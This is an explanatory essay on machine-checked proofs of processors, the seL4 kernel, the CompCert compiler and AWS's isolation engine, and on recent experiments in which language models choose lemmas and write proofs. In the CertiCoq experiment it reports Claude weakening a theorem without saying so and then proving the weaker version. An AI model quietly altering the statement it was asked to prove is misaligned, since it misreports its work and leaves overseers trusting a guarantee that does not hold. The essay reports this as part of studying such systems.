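The proof took nine weeks, with only Moore working on it full-time, and the team found no bugs. Brock, Kaufmann and Moore report in *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors* that there were more than 1,600 definitions and lemmas, while Moore's later slides give 1,200 lemmas. Hundreds of the lemmas are elementary facts about rounding and exponents that numerical analysts would take for granted in a paper. ACL2 could replay the whole proof in two hours, and Moore reran it whenever the team changed the proof.

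The theorem covers only the K5's microcode and assumes that the chip's adder, multiplier and rounding circuit work. The model of the rounding circuit appears on both sides of the equation, so the theorem alone can't show that this model rounds as the standard requires. AMD relied on exhaustive testing for infinities, signed zeros and "not a number" values. The team translated the microcode into ACL2 and described what each hardware unit did. No formal proof connected this model to the hardware, so the theorem applies to the chip only if the descriptions were accurate. The team had to correct them several times, for example when the range of an exponent was off by one, but none of the corrections exposed a bug.

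### From microcode to circuit designs

David Russinoff, who had moved from Computational Logic to AMD, next examined the K5's square-root microcode. His attempt at a proof exposed a bug that testing had missed. His paper *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* describes the change AMD made in response, after which ACL2 accepted the proof.

Russinoff worked much closer to the hardware for the K7, which AMD sold as the Athlon. His paper *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* proves that the processor's register-transfer level (RTL) designs for multiplication, division and square root meet IEEE 754. An RTL design uses logical operations on groups of bits to describe how data moves between registers from one clock cycle to the next. Engineers write it, and software tools turn it into gates.

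AMD also replaced hand translation with a program that converted its RTL designs into ACL2. According to Moore, AMD compared the translated designs with its own simulator on hundreds of millions of floating-point tests. The Athlon proofs uncovered bugs that a similar number of simulated tests had missed, and AMD fixed them before manufacture.

AMD's "Llano" processor has an integer divider that uses SRT, the division method the Pentium used. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, Russinoff models the divider at successively lower levels, from the algorithm down to the RTL design. The earlier published work he compares his with covers only the algorithm, so it would not catch a mistake in turning a correct algorithm into a circuit.

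At Intel, John Harrison used HOL Light to verify division and transcendental functions such as sines and exponentials. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) places this work in the same tradition as Russinoff's. On Intel's Itanium processors, division was a short program of multiply-and-add instructions, so a proof about it, like the K5 proof, had to assume that the basic instructions worked.

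Other Intel researchers started from the circuit. *Chips with Confidence*, a set of Intel slides, dates the verification of the Pentium Pro's complete floating-point unit to 1997–98. The chip had been on sale since 1995, and a bug in one of its instructions for converting floating-point numbers to integers had become known in 1997. Intel's tools used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of particular bits and so covers many inputs at once. A machine-checked argument then combined the results for the separate blocks. Intel made the technique part of production for later designs starting in 1999.

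### How chip makers divide the work

An equivalence checker automatically tries to prove that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for every input, or to find an input for which they differ. It works best when the descriptions have a similar structure. If two descriptions of a multiplier are equivalent, the check doesn't show that either one multiplies correctly, since both could contain the same mistake.

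Arm therefore combines the two methods, as Manjrekar (2025) explains in *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books*. Engineers first write a model of the RTL design in a restricted form of C++, and a commercial equivalence checker proves that the model and the design match. A translator then converts the model into ACL2, where people guide a proof that the model meets a specification written in terms of rational numbers. A more abstract model makes the ACL2 proof easier but the equivalence check harder, so the engineers have to balance the two.

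Multipliers show why people are still needed. An 8-bit multiplier produces eight partial products, much like the rows in long multiplication on paper, and has to add them. To do this quickly, the circuit repeatedly replaces three numbers x, y and z with two numbers s and c. In each position, the bit of s is 1 if an odd number of the three input bits are 1, and the bit of c is 1 if at least two of them are. The lemma that justifies the replacement is

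```
s + 2c = x + y + z
```

For example, if the bits are 1, 1 and 1, then s and c are both 1, and 1 + 2 = 3. Six such replacements reduce the eight numbers to two, which an ordinary adder can add. Applying the lemma six times proves that the total never changed, a shortcut unavailable to a solver that works only on individual bits.

Manjrekar wrote an experimental program that finds these replacements and applies the lemma automatically, and he proved the program correct in ACL2. The program takes less than a second on the summing part of a 64-bit multiplier, but people still have to guide the proof that the partial products are correct. Together, the two steps connect the arithmetic to the RTL design, but they rely on a commercial equivalence checker and a translator that ACL2 does not check.

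The 2026 work on ARCH, a language for describing hardware, switches methods at the same point. Automatic solvers handle operations up to what the paper calls the "multiplier wall", and structured Lean proofs handle those beyond it. One proof compares two designs for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. It works beyond the solvers' limit because the multiplier cancels out of the comparison.

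Once a company has built the models and libraries, such proofs can become routine. By 2015 Centaur, a small maker of PC processors, was translating 1.1 million lines of design code into a form ACL2 could use and re-running all its proofs every night on hundreds of machines. Moore reports that engineers could deal with an error the day after introducing it. One bug would have affected only 4 of 2^160 possible tests.

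### Has anyone proved a whole processor?

These commercial proofs cover only parts of a processor, mostly its arithmetic. They support Yudkowsky's account of people choosing lemmas for a prover. If he meant that engineers had validated a whole commercial chip this way, these proofs don't support that.

In the academic FM9001 project, Warren Hunt and Bishop Brock verified a whole processor. They used Nqthm, ACL2's predecessor, to prove that the processor's netlist, which lists its gates and the connections between them, correctly implements its machine instructions. LSI Logic produced the chip's layout from that netlist with conventional design tools, so the proof did not cover the layout or physical faults. Others at Computational Logic added proofs of an assembler, compilers and applications. Moore's slides list 3,326 lemmas for the assembler and its associated tools alone.

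Motorola's CAP, a signal processor from the 1990s, was much more complicated. It had 252 registers for data and control, and a single instruction could change well over 100 of them. Brock and colleagues believed it was the most complex processor anyone had formally specified in full. Brock used the specification to prove several CAP programs correct. Comparing it with Motorola's own model of the chip also exposed some bugs in the design. But only one small part of the hardware, the unit that generates memory addresses, had been proved to match the specification.

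Arithmetic suits this kind of proof because it is unusually easy to specify. The K5 theorem fits on one line, while the specification of a whole processor also has to cover interrupts, memory and every instruction. Moore says hardware companies have been more open to formal proof than software companies partly because hardware has clear specifications and partly because bugs found after manufacture are expensive to fix.

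## Proofs of an operating-system kernel and a compiler

An operating-system kernel, like a whole processor, is harder to specify than a divider. It must handle requests from programs that may be faulty or malicious, and it has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug can damage anything else on the machine. The seL4 kernel limits this risk by being small, with device drivers, for example, running outside it as ordinary programs. Its developers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, used Isabelle/HOL to prove that its C code meets its specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) dates the completed proof to July 2009.

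### Three descriptions of the same program

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The abstract specification describes what each operation does, in terms of sets, lists and trees. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code, which the team read into Isabelle along with a formal account of what C programs do.

The scheduler shows how seL4's abstract and executable specifications differ. seL4 runs many threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor, and the scheduler chooses which one runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it keeps a queue for each priority level, searches the queues from the highest priority down and picks the first ready thread. The C code does the same with pointers and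 arrays.

Each proof shows that one description refines another, meaning that the more abstract description allows every behaviour of the more detailed one. For example, the abstract scheduler leaves a choice open, and the executable scheduler always makes one of the permitted choices. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In the model, user programs can change any memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem also covers programs that try to attack seL4.

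The team first wrote the executable specification as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and ran it on simulated hardware. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle, and programmers rewrote it by hand in C for speed. Nobody has to trust the translation or the rewriting, because the refinement proof would fail if a mistake in either made the C code depart from the abstract specification.

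### The lemma for one system call

A refinement theorem covers every possible run of a program, including runs that never end. To prove it, the team chose a relation between the states of the detailed program and those of the abstract description. They showed that whenever two states are related and the program takes a step, the abstract description can take a step that leaves the new states related. By induction, the abstract description allows the whole run.

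A system call is a request from a program to the operating-system kernel, and seL4 has six of them. One is "yield", with which a thread gives up its turn so that the scheduler can choose again. In simplified form, the lemma for the scheduler's part of this call is:

> Suppose R relates the abstract state a to the executable state e, and the invariants hold in both. Then the executable version does not fail when it starts from e, and for every state e′ it can reach, the abstract version can go from a to some a′ that R relates to e′.

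The matching step is easy to find. The executable scheduler checks that a thread is ready before switching to it. Under R, a thread that is ready in e is also ready in a, so the abstract scheduler could pick the same one. If the search finds no ready thread, the executable scheduler switches to the idle thread, which the abstract scheduler may do at any time.

The lemma, however, has to assume that every queue entry refers to a real thread, and this invariant also needs a proof. The search follows references stored in the queues, and if one pointed to memory that no longer held a thread, the check would read garbage.

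A second lemma relates the C version to the executable one. Here R must also relate each queue, which is a list in the executable specification, to the linked records that represent it in memory. "Does not fail" now rules out reading an invalid address or breaking the rules of the C standard. Most C functions have two such lemmas, one for each refinement. The team built these from lemmas about smaller pieces of code, much as the programmers had built the functions.

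The abstract specification sets no scheduling policy. In the 2009 version, the abstract scheduler could choose the idle thread even when other threads were ready, so a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would have met this part of the specification.

### Why most of the work went into invariants

About 80% of the effort in the first refinement went into more than 150 invariants, and 20% into matching steps. Each invariant must hold after every operation, including operations unrelated to the data it describes. If an invariant requires the links in a scheduler queue to be correct, the team must show that no other code accidentally overwrites them. Adding a thread to the queue also temporarily breaks the invariant, so the team must show that the code restores it.

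The hardest invariants concern the reuse of memory. A seL4 program needs a capability, an unforgeable token, for almost everything it does. A capability to free memory lets a program turn that memory into objects such as threads, and later use the same memory for something else. Reuse is safe only if nothing still refers to the old objects. Instead of searching the whole memory for references, seL4 keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks whether the capability to the free memory has any children in the tree. Slightly simplified, three invariants make this check sufficient:

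1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. If an object lies in a region of free memory, every capability to the object descends from the capability to the region.
3. If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first, directly or indirectly.

Suppose the capability to the region has no children. By the second invariant, no capabilities exist to any object in the region. By the first, those objects contain no references. By the third, any reference to them would require a reference back, so nothing refers to them and the memory is safe to reuse.

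In the C code, this check is a single pointer comparison, but justifying it involves every object in memory. The team then had to prove that deleting an object also preserves these invariants.

### Size, effort and bugs

The *seL4* paper gives the size of each description and of the proofs between them.

| Description | Lines in Isabelle | Invariants | Proof linking it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
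| Abstract specification | 4,900 | about 75 | |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | about 80 | 110,000 lines |
| C code | 15,000 | 0 | 55,000 lines |

With libraries and other supporting material, the proof came to about 200,000 lines. seL4 itself had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code. It left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the system up.

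Published figures for the effort differ because they count different things. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that this includes exploratory work and models the team later dropped. Designing and programming seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The other 11 went into the proof about seL4 itself, with eight for the first refinement and three for the second.

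Klein instead gives "about twelve" person-years for verifying seL4 itself. He most likely included the two specifications, which took another seven person-months, for a total of about 11.6 person-years.

The seL4 team estimated that a similar proof for a new operating-system kernel would take six person-years. They also compared their costs with those of conventional security certification, which the 2009 paper put at $10,000 per line of code. Klein and colleagues later corrected this to $1,000, calling the earlier figure a typo. The seL4 project cost $362 per line, so the proof still looks cheaper, but by much less than the 2009 figure suggested.

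Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places where someone had forgotten to update the code. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero instead. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the system or created a security hole.

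None of the 144 bugs was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement had already exposed those. That refinement led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. About half of the changes fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

### Extending the theorem to binary code and security

To remove the 2009 theorem's assumption that the compiler was correct, the team compared the C code with the machine code that the compiler GCC produced from it. They used an existing formal model of ARM's instruction set and a tool that converts each compiled function into a mathematical function. Automatic solvers then tried to prove that each compiled function refines the corresponding C function. To handle loops, the software searched for points where the two executions correspond and used induction from one such point to the next.

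With GCC at a moderate optimisation level, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly, which that proof had already assumed to be correct. At the higher level that seL4 normally uses, it had worked for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The extension took about two person-years. (AI agents at Google DeepMind have since proved the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal correct, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.)

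The team also used the refinement theorem as a lemma in security proofs. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission. The team proved it for the abstract specification alone, and the refinement theorem extended the result to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, and they estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken more than ten times the effort.

Confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn another program's secrets, was harder because refinement doesn't preserve it. Suppose the abstract specification allows either of two threads to run next. An implementation that chose between them according to a secret bit would be a valid refinement, but it would reveal the bit. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proof took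 another 20.4 person-months.

### What a change costs

After every change to the code, an automated system reruns the proofs and identifies which parts of them fail. Klein and colleagues report how long some of the proof repairs took.

| Change | Size of the change | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about a day's work | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | a day's work | about a week at most |
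| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use "reply" capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The last change was small, but it took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The new capabilities are created during message delivery and disappear after one use, whereas the existing invariants assumed that creation and deletion happened only under carefully controlled conditions. Some of those invariants were false for the new code, so the team had to change them and prove them again for all of seL4. The effort depended more on how many invariants a change affected than on how much code it touched. The same would apply to a program that had to prove each rewrite of its own code correct.

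Invariants sometimes saved work too. In one case, knowing what was always true let the programmers replace an optimisation of about 20 lines with one line.

The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014 and about 500,000 by 2015, and have kept growing since. As of December 2025, the seL4 project had proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, though not every property was available for every configuration, and the multicore version was still unverified. By the project's own count, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code through testing or use since 2009, though defects have been found in unverified parts of seL4.

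### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

The check on seL4's machine code has to run again each time someone compiles seL4. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in Rocq, doesn't need such a check because the proof is about the compiler itself. Its main theorem covers every program that it will ever compile:

> If the source program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, then every behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows.

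"Behaviour" here means what an outside observer could see: the program's inputs and outputs, whether it stops, and the result it returns. It doesn't include running time. The theorem needs the word "allows" because C leaves some decisions to the compiler, such as which function to call first in `f() + g()`.

The condition about undefined behaviour excludes programs that break certain rules of C, for example by reading past the end of an array. It also prevented the seL4 team from relying on CompCert, because seL4 deliberately converts integers to pointers. As Klein and colleagues understood CompCert's theorem in 2014, it did not cover code that does this. CompCert translated seL4 as they expected, but they had no guarantee that the translation was correct.

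A compiler works in passes, each of which makes one kind of change. In 2009 the verified part of CompCert had 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and machine code. One kind of pass replaces calculations whose result the compiler can work out in advance:

```
before:  y = 3;  x = y + 2;
after:   y = 3;  x = 5;
```

The pass first analyses the program and records that y is 3 when the second statement begins. The correctness proof for such a pass starts by defining when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. Here, two states match if both programs have reached the same statement and their variables have the same values. The proof also needs the invariant that every fact the analysis recorded about a point in the program is true whenever the program reaches that point. When the old program computes y + 2, the invariant guarantees that the result is 5. The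 new program stores 5 directly, so the states still match.

Most of the passes have a lemma of this form, called a simulation:

> If two states match and the old program takes a step, the new program can take zero or more steps, with the same inputs and outputs, so that the resulting states match.

The proof must allow the new program to take zero steps because a compiler pass may delete an instruction. But if the new program could take zero steps forever, an old program that loops endlessly might match a new one that has stopped. The proof rules this out with a quantity that shrinks each time the new program takes no step and cannot shrink forever.

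The seL4 lemmas start from a step of the detailed program and look for a matching abstract step, while the compiler lemmas start from a step of the source program and look for matching steps in the compiled program. Starting from the source is usually easier for a compiler because one source instruction often becomes several machine instructions, and a state partway through them may match nothing in the source. It is enough because the compiled program is deterministic, so it has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. If that behaviour matches the source program's, there are no others to check.

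Each simulation involves only the languages before and after its pass. The proof of the whole compiler joins the simulations end to end, just as the seL4 team joined its two refinements. A developer who improves one optimisation has to redo the simulation proof for that pass, but not for the other 13. Changing an intermediate language takes more work, because it affects the passes on both sides.

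Some of CompCert's passes separate search from checking, as interactive theorem provers do. To decide which variables to keep in the processor's registers, CompCert runs an unverified program that looks for a good assignment. A verified checker then confirms that variables in use at the same time don't overwrite each other. If the search program makes a mistake, the compiler reports an error instead of producing bad code.

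Leroy estimated in 2009 that the compiler project had taken about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years. About three quarters of the lines were proof, and a typical compiler pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines, including its proof.

### How the two projects divided the work

The people working on seL4 and CompCert chose the relations, the invariants and most of the intermediate statements, which is the division of labour that Yudkowsky described. Klein writes that the seL4 proof was too large for any one team member to keep fully in their head. Each member could work on one function or invariant and rely on the statements that others had proved.

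The lemmas separate the parts of CompCert from each other much better than they separate the parts of seL4. A compiler pass translates a program from one language into another, and the next pass depends only on the resulting program. The functions of seL4 all operate on the same memory, so a lemma about one function depends on invariants that every other function must preserve. Klein says that operating-system kernels of this type typically lack the modularity that helps proofs scale, and he expects application programs to be easier to verify. But he thought it infeasible at the time to prove the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines of code, even well-structured ones.

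### A recent industrial proof

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, many of which share a physical computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In June 2026 AWS released servers, based on its Graviton5 processor, in which a small component of the hypervisor called the Nitro Isolation Engine does this job. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must send the engine a request to carry out any operation that touches a customer's data, and the engine checks each request.

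AWS designed the engine so that it could be proved correct. Its programmers used a subset of Rust that omits features that are hard to reason about, and they proved the code correct in Isabelle/HOL. Each operation has a contract that specifies what must be true beforehand and what the operation guarantees afterward. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a virtual processor that requests to be turned on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. The formal contract for this case is long because it also has to describe all the checks that the engine has already made.

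A refinement proof connects these contracts to a simpler specification in which each request is a single step. AWS uses that specification to prove confidentiality. If two states look the same to an observer before a step, they must still look the same afterward, apart from information the engine may deliberately release. For example, suppose two machines differ only in a secret register. A program that sets a public register to 1 on only one of them, because of the secret's value, would fail this requirement because an observer could tell the machines apart.

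The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 when AWS announced the project in December (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). When the proof had about 250,000 lines, Isabelle took only half an hour to check it on an ordinary laptop, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*.

Mulligan's announcement claimed functional correctness for all of the engine's operations, but AWS's 2026 accounts describe a more limited proof. Chong, Dockins and colleagues say it covers the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. They plan to extend it to other functions, including managing attached devices and virtual interrupts. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proof assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. He says AWS plans to let third parties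 inspect the code and the proofs.

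## Proofs whose lemmas are chosen by language models

People chose the most important lemmas in the proofs about the K5, seL4 and CompCert. Language models can now propose lemmas too. Because the proof assistant's kernel still checks every proof, people need to choose lemmas only where the models' proposals aren't good enough.

Language models are at a disadvantage in proving that a program meets its specification because, as Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), almost no text explains how to do it, whereas mathematics textbooks are full of explained proofs. Each program also defines its own functions, and no library has lemmas about them. Li and colleagues respond with hierarchical proof search, in which a model splits a theorem into lemmas, splits the most complex of those again, and only then tries to prove the pieces. They trained a fairly small model, with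 8 billion parameters, to do both the splitting and the proving.

### Proposing lemmas and testing them

One of their examples is a Lean function that takes a list in which one number occurs once and all the others occur twice. It searches the list from the start and returns the first number that occurs once. The system proved it correct with six lemmas:

1. The program's own way of counting a number gives the number of times it occurs.
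2. Some number in the list occurs exactly once.
3. If the part of the list still to be searched contains a number that occurs once in the whole list, the search returns such a number.
4. The function's result occurs exactly once.
5. If two numbers in the list each occur once, they are the same number.
6. Every number in the list other than the result occurs twice.

The third lemma is a generalisation like the one for `itrev`. The function starts with the whole list, but the induction needs a statement about whatever part remains.

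When the model proposes a split, it also has to write a proof that the lemmas imply the theorem, and Lean checks that proof first. This check isn't enough, because the lemmas might be false. For example, one can prove anything from the "lemma" that some list is empty and has a positive length. A program called quickcheck therefore tests each lemma on random inputs, and one counterexample is enough to reject the split.

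The lemmas should also be simpler than the theorem. To measure this, the system counts the operators in each statement, such as "and", "for all" and the operations on numbers and lists. If the theorem has a count of D and the lemmas have counts d₁ to dₖ, the score is

```
m     = T · log(exp(d₁/T) + ... + exp(dₖ/T))
score = max(1 − m/D, 0)
```

Here m is slightly more than the largest of the lemmas' counts, and the constant T sets how much the other lemmas add. For the function above, D is 18. If T were 1, a split into two lemmas with counts of 7 and 8 would score about 0.54. A lemma that merely restated the theorem would score 0. Li and colleagues also used this score as the reward when training the model to split theorems.

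The count is crude, since the generalised theorem about `itrev` has more operators than the original and would score 0. But it predicted success well on Verina, one of three sets of test problems. Given one problem the system solved and one it didn't, the solved one had the simpler lemmas about 90% of the time.

The system always splits the open statement with the highest count, for up to 128 rounds or until it has 32 open lemmas. The model then writes a proof of each remaining lemma. If Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and tries again, also for up to 128 rounds.

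Depending on the problem set, Lean rejected 45–59% of the proposed splits, and quickcheck found a false lemma in 32–46% of runs.

| Problem set | Problems | Proved | Disproved by a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | 68.8% | 23 |
| Clever | 161 | 54.0% | 10 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 62.3% | 14 |

Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of the 427 problems. Another 47 were impossible to prove because the program didn't meet its specification. The best competing system proved 23.8%, but the comparison is uneven because most competitors had 128 independent attempts at a complete proof, while Goedel-Code-Prover had up to 32 runs, each with many rounds of splitting and repair.

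Experiments that change one part of a system at a time give better evidence for splitting theorems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the Verina problems when it had to write whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro split the theorems for it first. Splitting also uses more computation, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the success rates of systems that didn't split theorems soon levelled off as they made more attempts.

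### Longer proofs

The proofs Goedel-Code-Prover found average 130 to 167 lines, and each is about one small program. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on a much larger proof by having it reprove seL4's theorems one at a time.

The system gives a language model the current goal, generates 128 possible next steps and runs them in Isabelle. If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. It discards goals that have counterexamples and continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search fails, it passes the best remaining goals to Sledgehammer. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model generated 8,445 steps. Of these, 44% led to duplicates of other goals, and just over half of the remaining goals were false.

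The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It did much worse on hard theorems, proving only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36% of the lines in the human proofs. seL4's developers had already chosen every statement, including the invariants that took most of their effort. The experiment shows that a model can prove many lemmas once people have stated them, but it doesn't test whether a model could have found those lemmas.

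An experiment with CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language, gave the model more to decide. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to prove that one of the compiler's passes was correct. The pass gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f (g x)` becomes:

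```
let a = g x in
let b = f a in
b
```

Human experts had already proved a related pass correct, over several months. Claude first tried to finish an abandoned human proof of the new pass, about 1,200 lines long, but got stuck. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again, using the proof of the related pass as a template. After about 96 hours and 114 prompts from her, Claude completed a proof of 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the template. She did not record her own hours. The months spent on the template also included inventing the proof technique, so the two times don't cover the same work.

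Many of the prompts were only instructions to continue or to do a particular part next, and Claude stated and proved many helper lemmas without being told to. But some of the help was mathematical. Claude's first version of the main theorem left out "for any code that runs afterwards", which made the induction hypothesis too weak, just as leaving out "for all `ys`" does for `itrev`. Claude fixed this after Paraskevopoulou pointed it out. Later it got stuck on a case where the same variable could appear twice in a list. She suggested proving that the two occurrences must have the same value, and wrote out the lemmas for it. She also corrected two tactic commands by hand.

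Theorem Labs, a company, reports the highest success rate, for its own work. In its *lf-lean* (2026), AI models translate the 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on proofs about programs, from Rocq into Lean and prove that each translation is equivalent to the original. The company says the models did this for 1,237 statements (97%) without help. Six of the other 39 were very hard and held up the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33.

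More than 90% of the textbook's statements build on earlier ones, so the work was already divided. Models never succeeded when they had to handle a statement together with more than nine of the statements it depended on. Theorem Labs therefore gave the model the earlier statements already translated and verified, leaving only the new one to handle.

The company also claims a speed-up of more than 350 times over manual verification. It estimated that the manual work would take 2.5 person-years, based on productivity in projects such as seL4 and CompCert, but nobody did the work by hand. Its figure of 15 hours doesn't include the time spent building the software that sets and checks the tasks.

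### When the model changes or writes the specification

In the most worrying event of the CertiCoq experiment, Claude weakened a theorem without saying so and then gave a valid proof of it. Paraskevopoulou wanted to show that if a program runs forever, so does its compiled version. The standard method is to give each program a budget of steps and prove that whenever the original program uses up its budget, the compiled program uses up a budget at least as large. Claude couldn't prove this, so it removed "at least as large" from the theorem and set the compiled program's budget to zero. Any program uses up a budget of zero, so the new theorem no longer showed that the compiled program runs forever. Rocq accepted the proof, and the change was noticed only during the proof of a later theorem.

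The original statement was false for this pass. Claude found the counterexample of applying one variable to another, which counts as three steps before compilation and two afterwards. The finished theorem covers only programs that stop.

In that experiment a person knew what the theorem was supposed to say. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could work out the specification itself. It used 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. For each issue, AI agents that could see the correct fix built a formal specification, an implementation and a proof. Verifying a whole project would have been impractical, so the proofs assume axioms about what the existing functions do. The team tested these axioms on random inputs and had other models look for mistakes.

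Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues with different kinds of help. The table shows how often its fixes passed the project's hidden tests. The second and fourth figures are averages across three verification tools.

| Help given to Claude | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification and prove its code against it | 84.8% |
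| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

A correct specification also shows where the fix belongs, so the fairest comparison is with 88.2%. The gain over that figure is 6.9 percentage points, some of which may come from the specification supplying details that the original issue left vague. Claude did not benefit from writing its own specification.

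Specifications were a bigger obstacle than proofs. When Ma and colleagues counted a fix as a success only if Claude had also proved its code against its own specification, the success rate changed by at most 1.6 points. When they asked for a specification alone, only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. The most common defect, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left out part of what the issue required. A real fix often involves several functions, and if the specification describes only one, the proof can be valid while the others are still wrong. The auditors were language models, so these percentages are estimates.

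Tests alone aren't a good substitute for a specification. Without help, Claude passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 issues, but the auditors found inputs on which 134 of those fixes gave wrong results.

### When the code changes

A proof can also stop working when someone reorganises the code without changing what it does. Suppose a programmer moves the body of `larger`, the function from the first section, into a helper function:

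```
def larger_body (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat := larger_body a b
```

The theorem is still true, but the old proof fails. The command `unfold larger` now produces only `larger_body a b`, so there is no "if" for `split` to divide into cases. Changing the command to `unfold larger larger_body` repairs the proof.

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), Mandiga and Li made 458 changes to small Lean programs. They proved in Lean that each new version computes the same function as the old one, then rechecked the old proofs without editing them. After changes that moved code into a helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13–27% of the proofs written by three specialised models.

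So fragile proofs aren't unique to language models, but the numbers don't show that models generally write sturdier proofs than people do. The human proofs were for easier problems, and nobody had written them with later changes in mind. The models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, had proved only 14–16% of the original programs in five attempts.

Most of the failures were easy to repair. Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name to an existing command, as in the example above, and this fixed 109 of the 139 proofs where it was possible. Such repairs need no new lemma, whereas adding "reply" capabilities to seL4 required new invariants. The experiment doesn't show whether models could handle a change like the one to seL4, because none of the changes it tested altered what a program does.

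### Which tasks people still do

The experiments with longer proofs divided the work in different ways.

| Experiment | Who set the specification | Who chose the lemmas | Who wrote the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, small programs | Authors of the problem sets | Model | Model |
| He and colleagues, seL4 | seL4's developers | seL4's developers | Model |
| Paraskevopoulou, compiler pass | Model, corrected by a person | Model, with an earlier proof as a template and a person's help | Model, apart from two commands |
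| Theorem Labs, textbook | A program written by the company | Textbook | Models, apart from six statements |

A person no longer has to choose every lemma. For small programs, a model can often choose all of them, though many of its guesses fail. In the compiler proof, Claude found most of the helper lemmas, but people had invented the proof technique, and Paraskevopoulou supplied the key idea when Claude got stuck. None of these experiments asked a model to find the invariants for a new system as large as seL4. They also used models from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer models may need less help.

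A person still has to specify what the program should do and check that the model hasn't weakened the theorem. Theorem Labs reduced this work by writing one program that generates the specification for every translation. This was possible because the original text already defines what a correct translation must mean. Bug reports and feature requests don't include such a definition.

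## Why a longer proof is not a less reliable one

Yudkowsky claims that a formal proof of ten billion steps is just as reliable as a proof of ten. He is very nearly right, and the claim matters because language models now write proofs that nobody may ever read in full.

### How mistakes add up without a checker

Suppose that each step of an argument has a chance e of being wrong, and that mistakes in different steps are independent. All n steps are right with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one mistake is

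```
1 − (1 − e)^n
```

Someone who makes an average of one mistake in every 10,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of making at least one mistake in an argument of ten steps, a 63% chance in one of 10,000, and a chance above 99.99% in one of 100,000. To keep that chance at 1% over ten billion steps, the person would have to average no more than one mistake per trillion steps.

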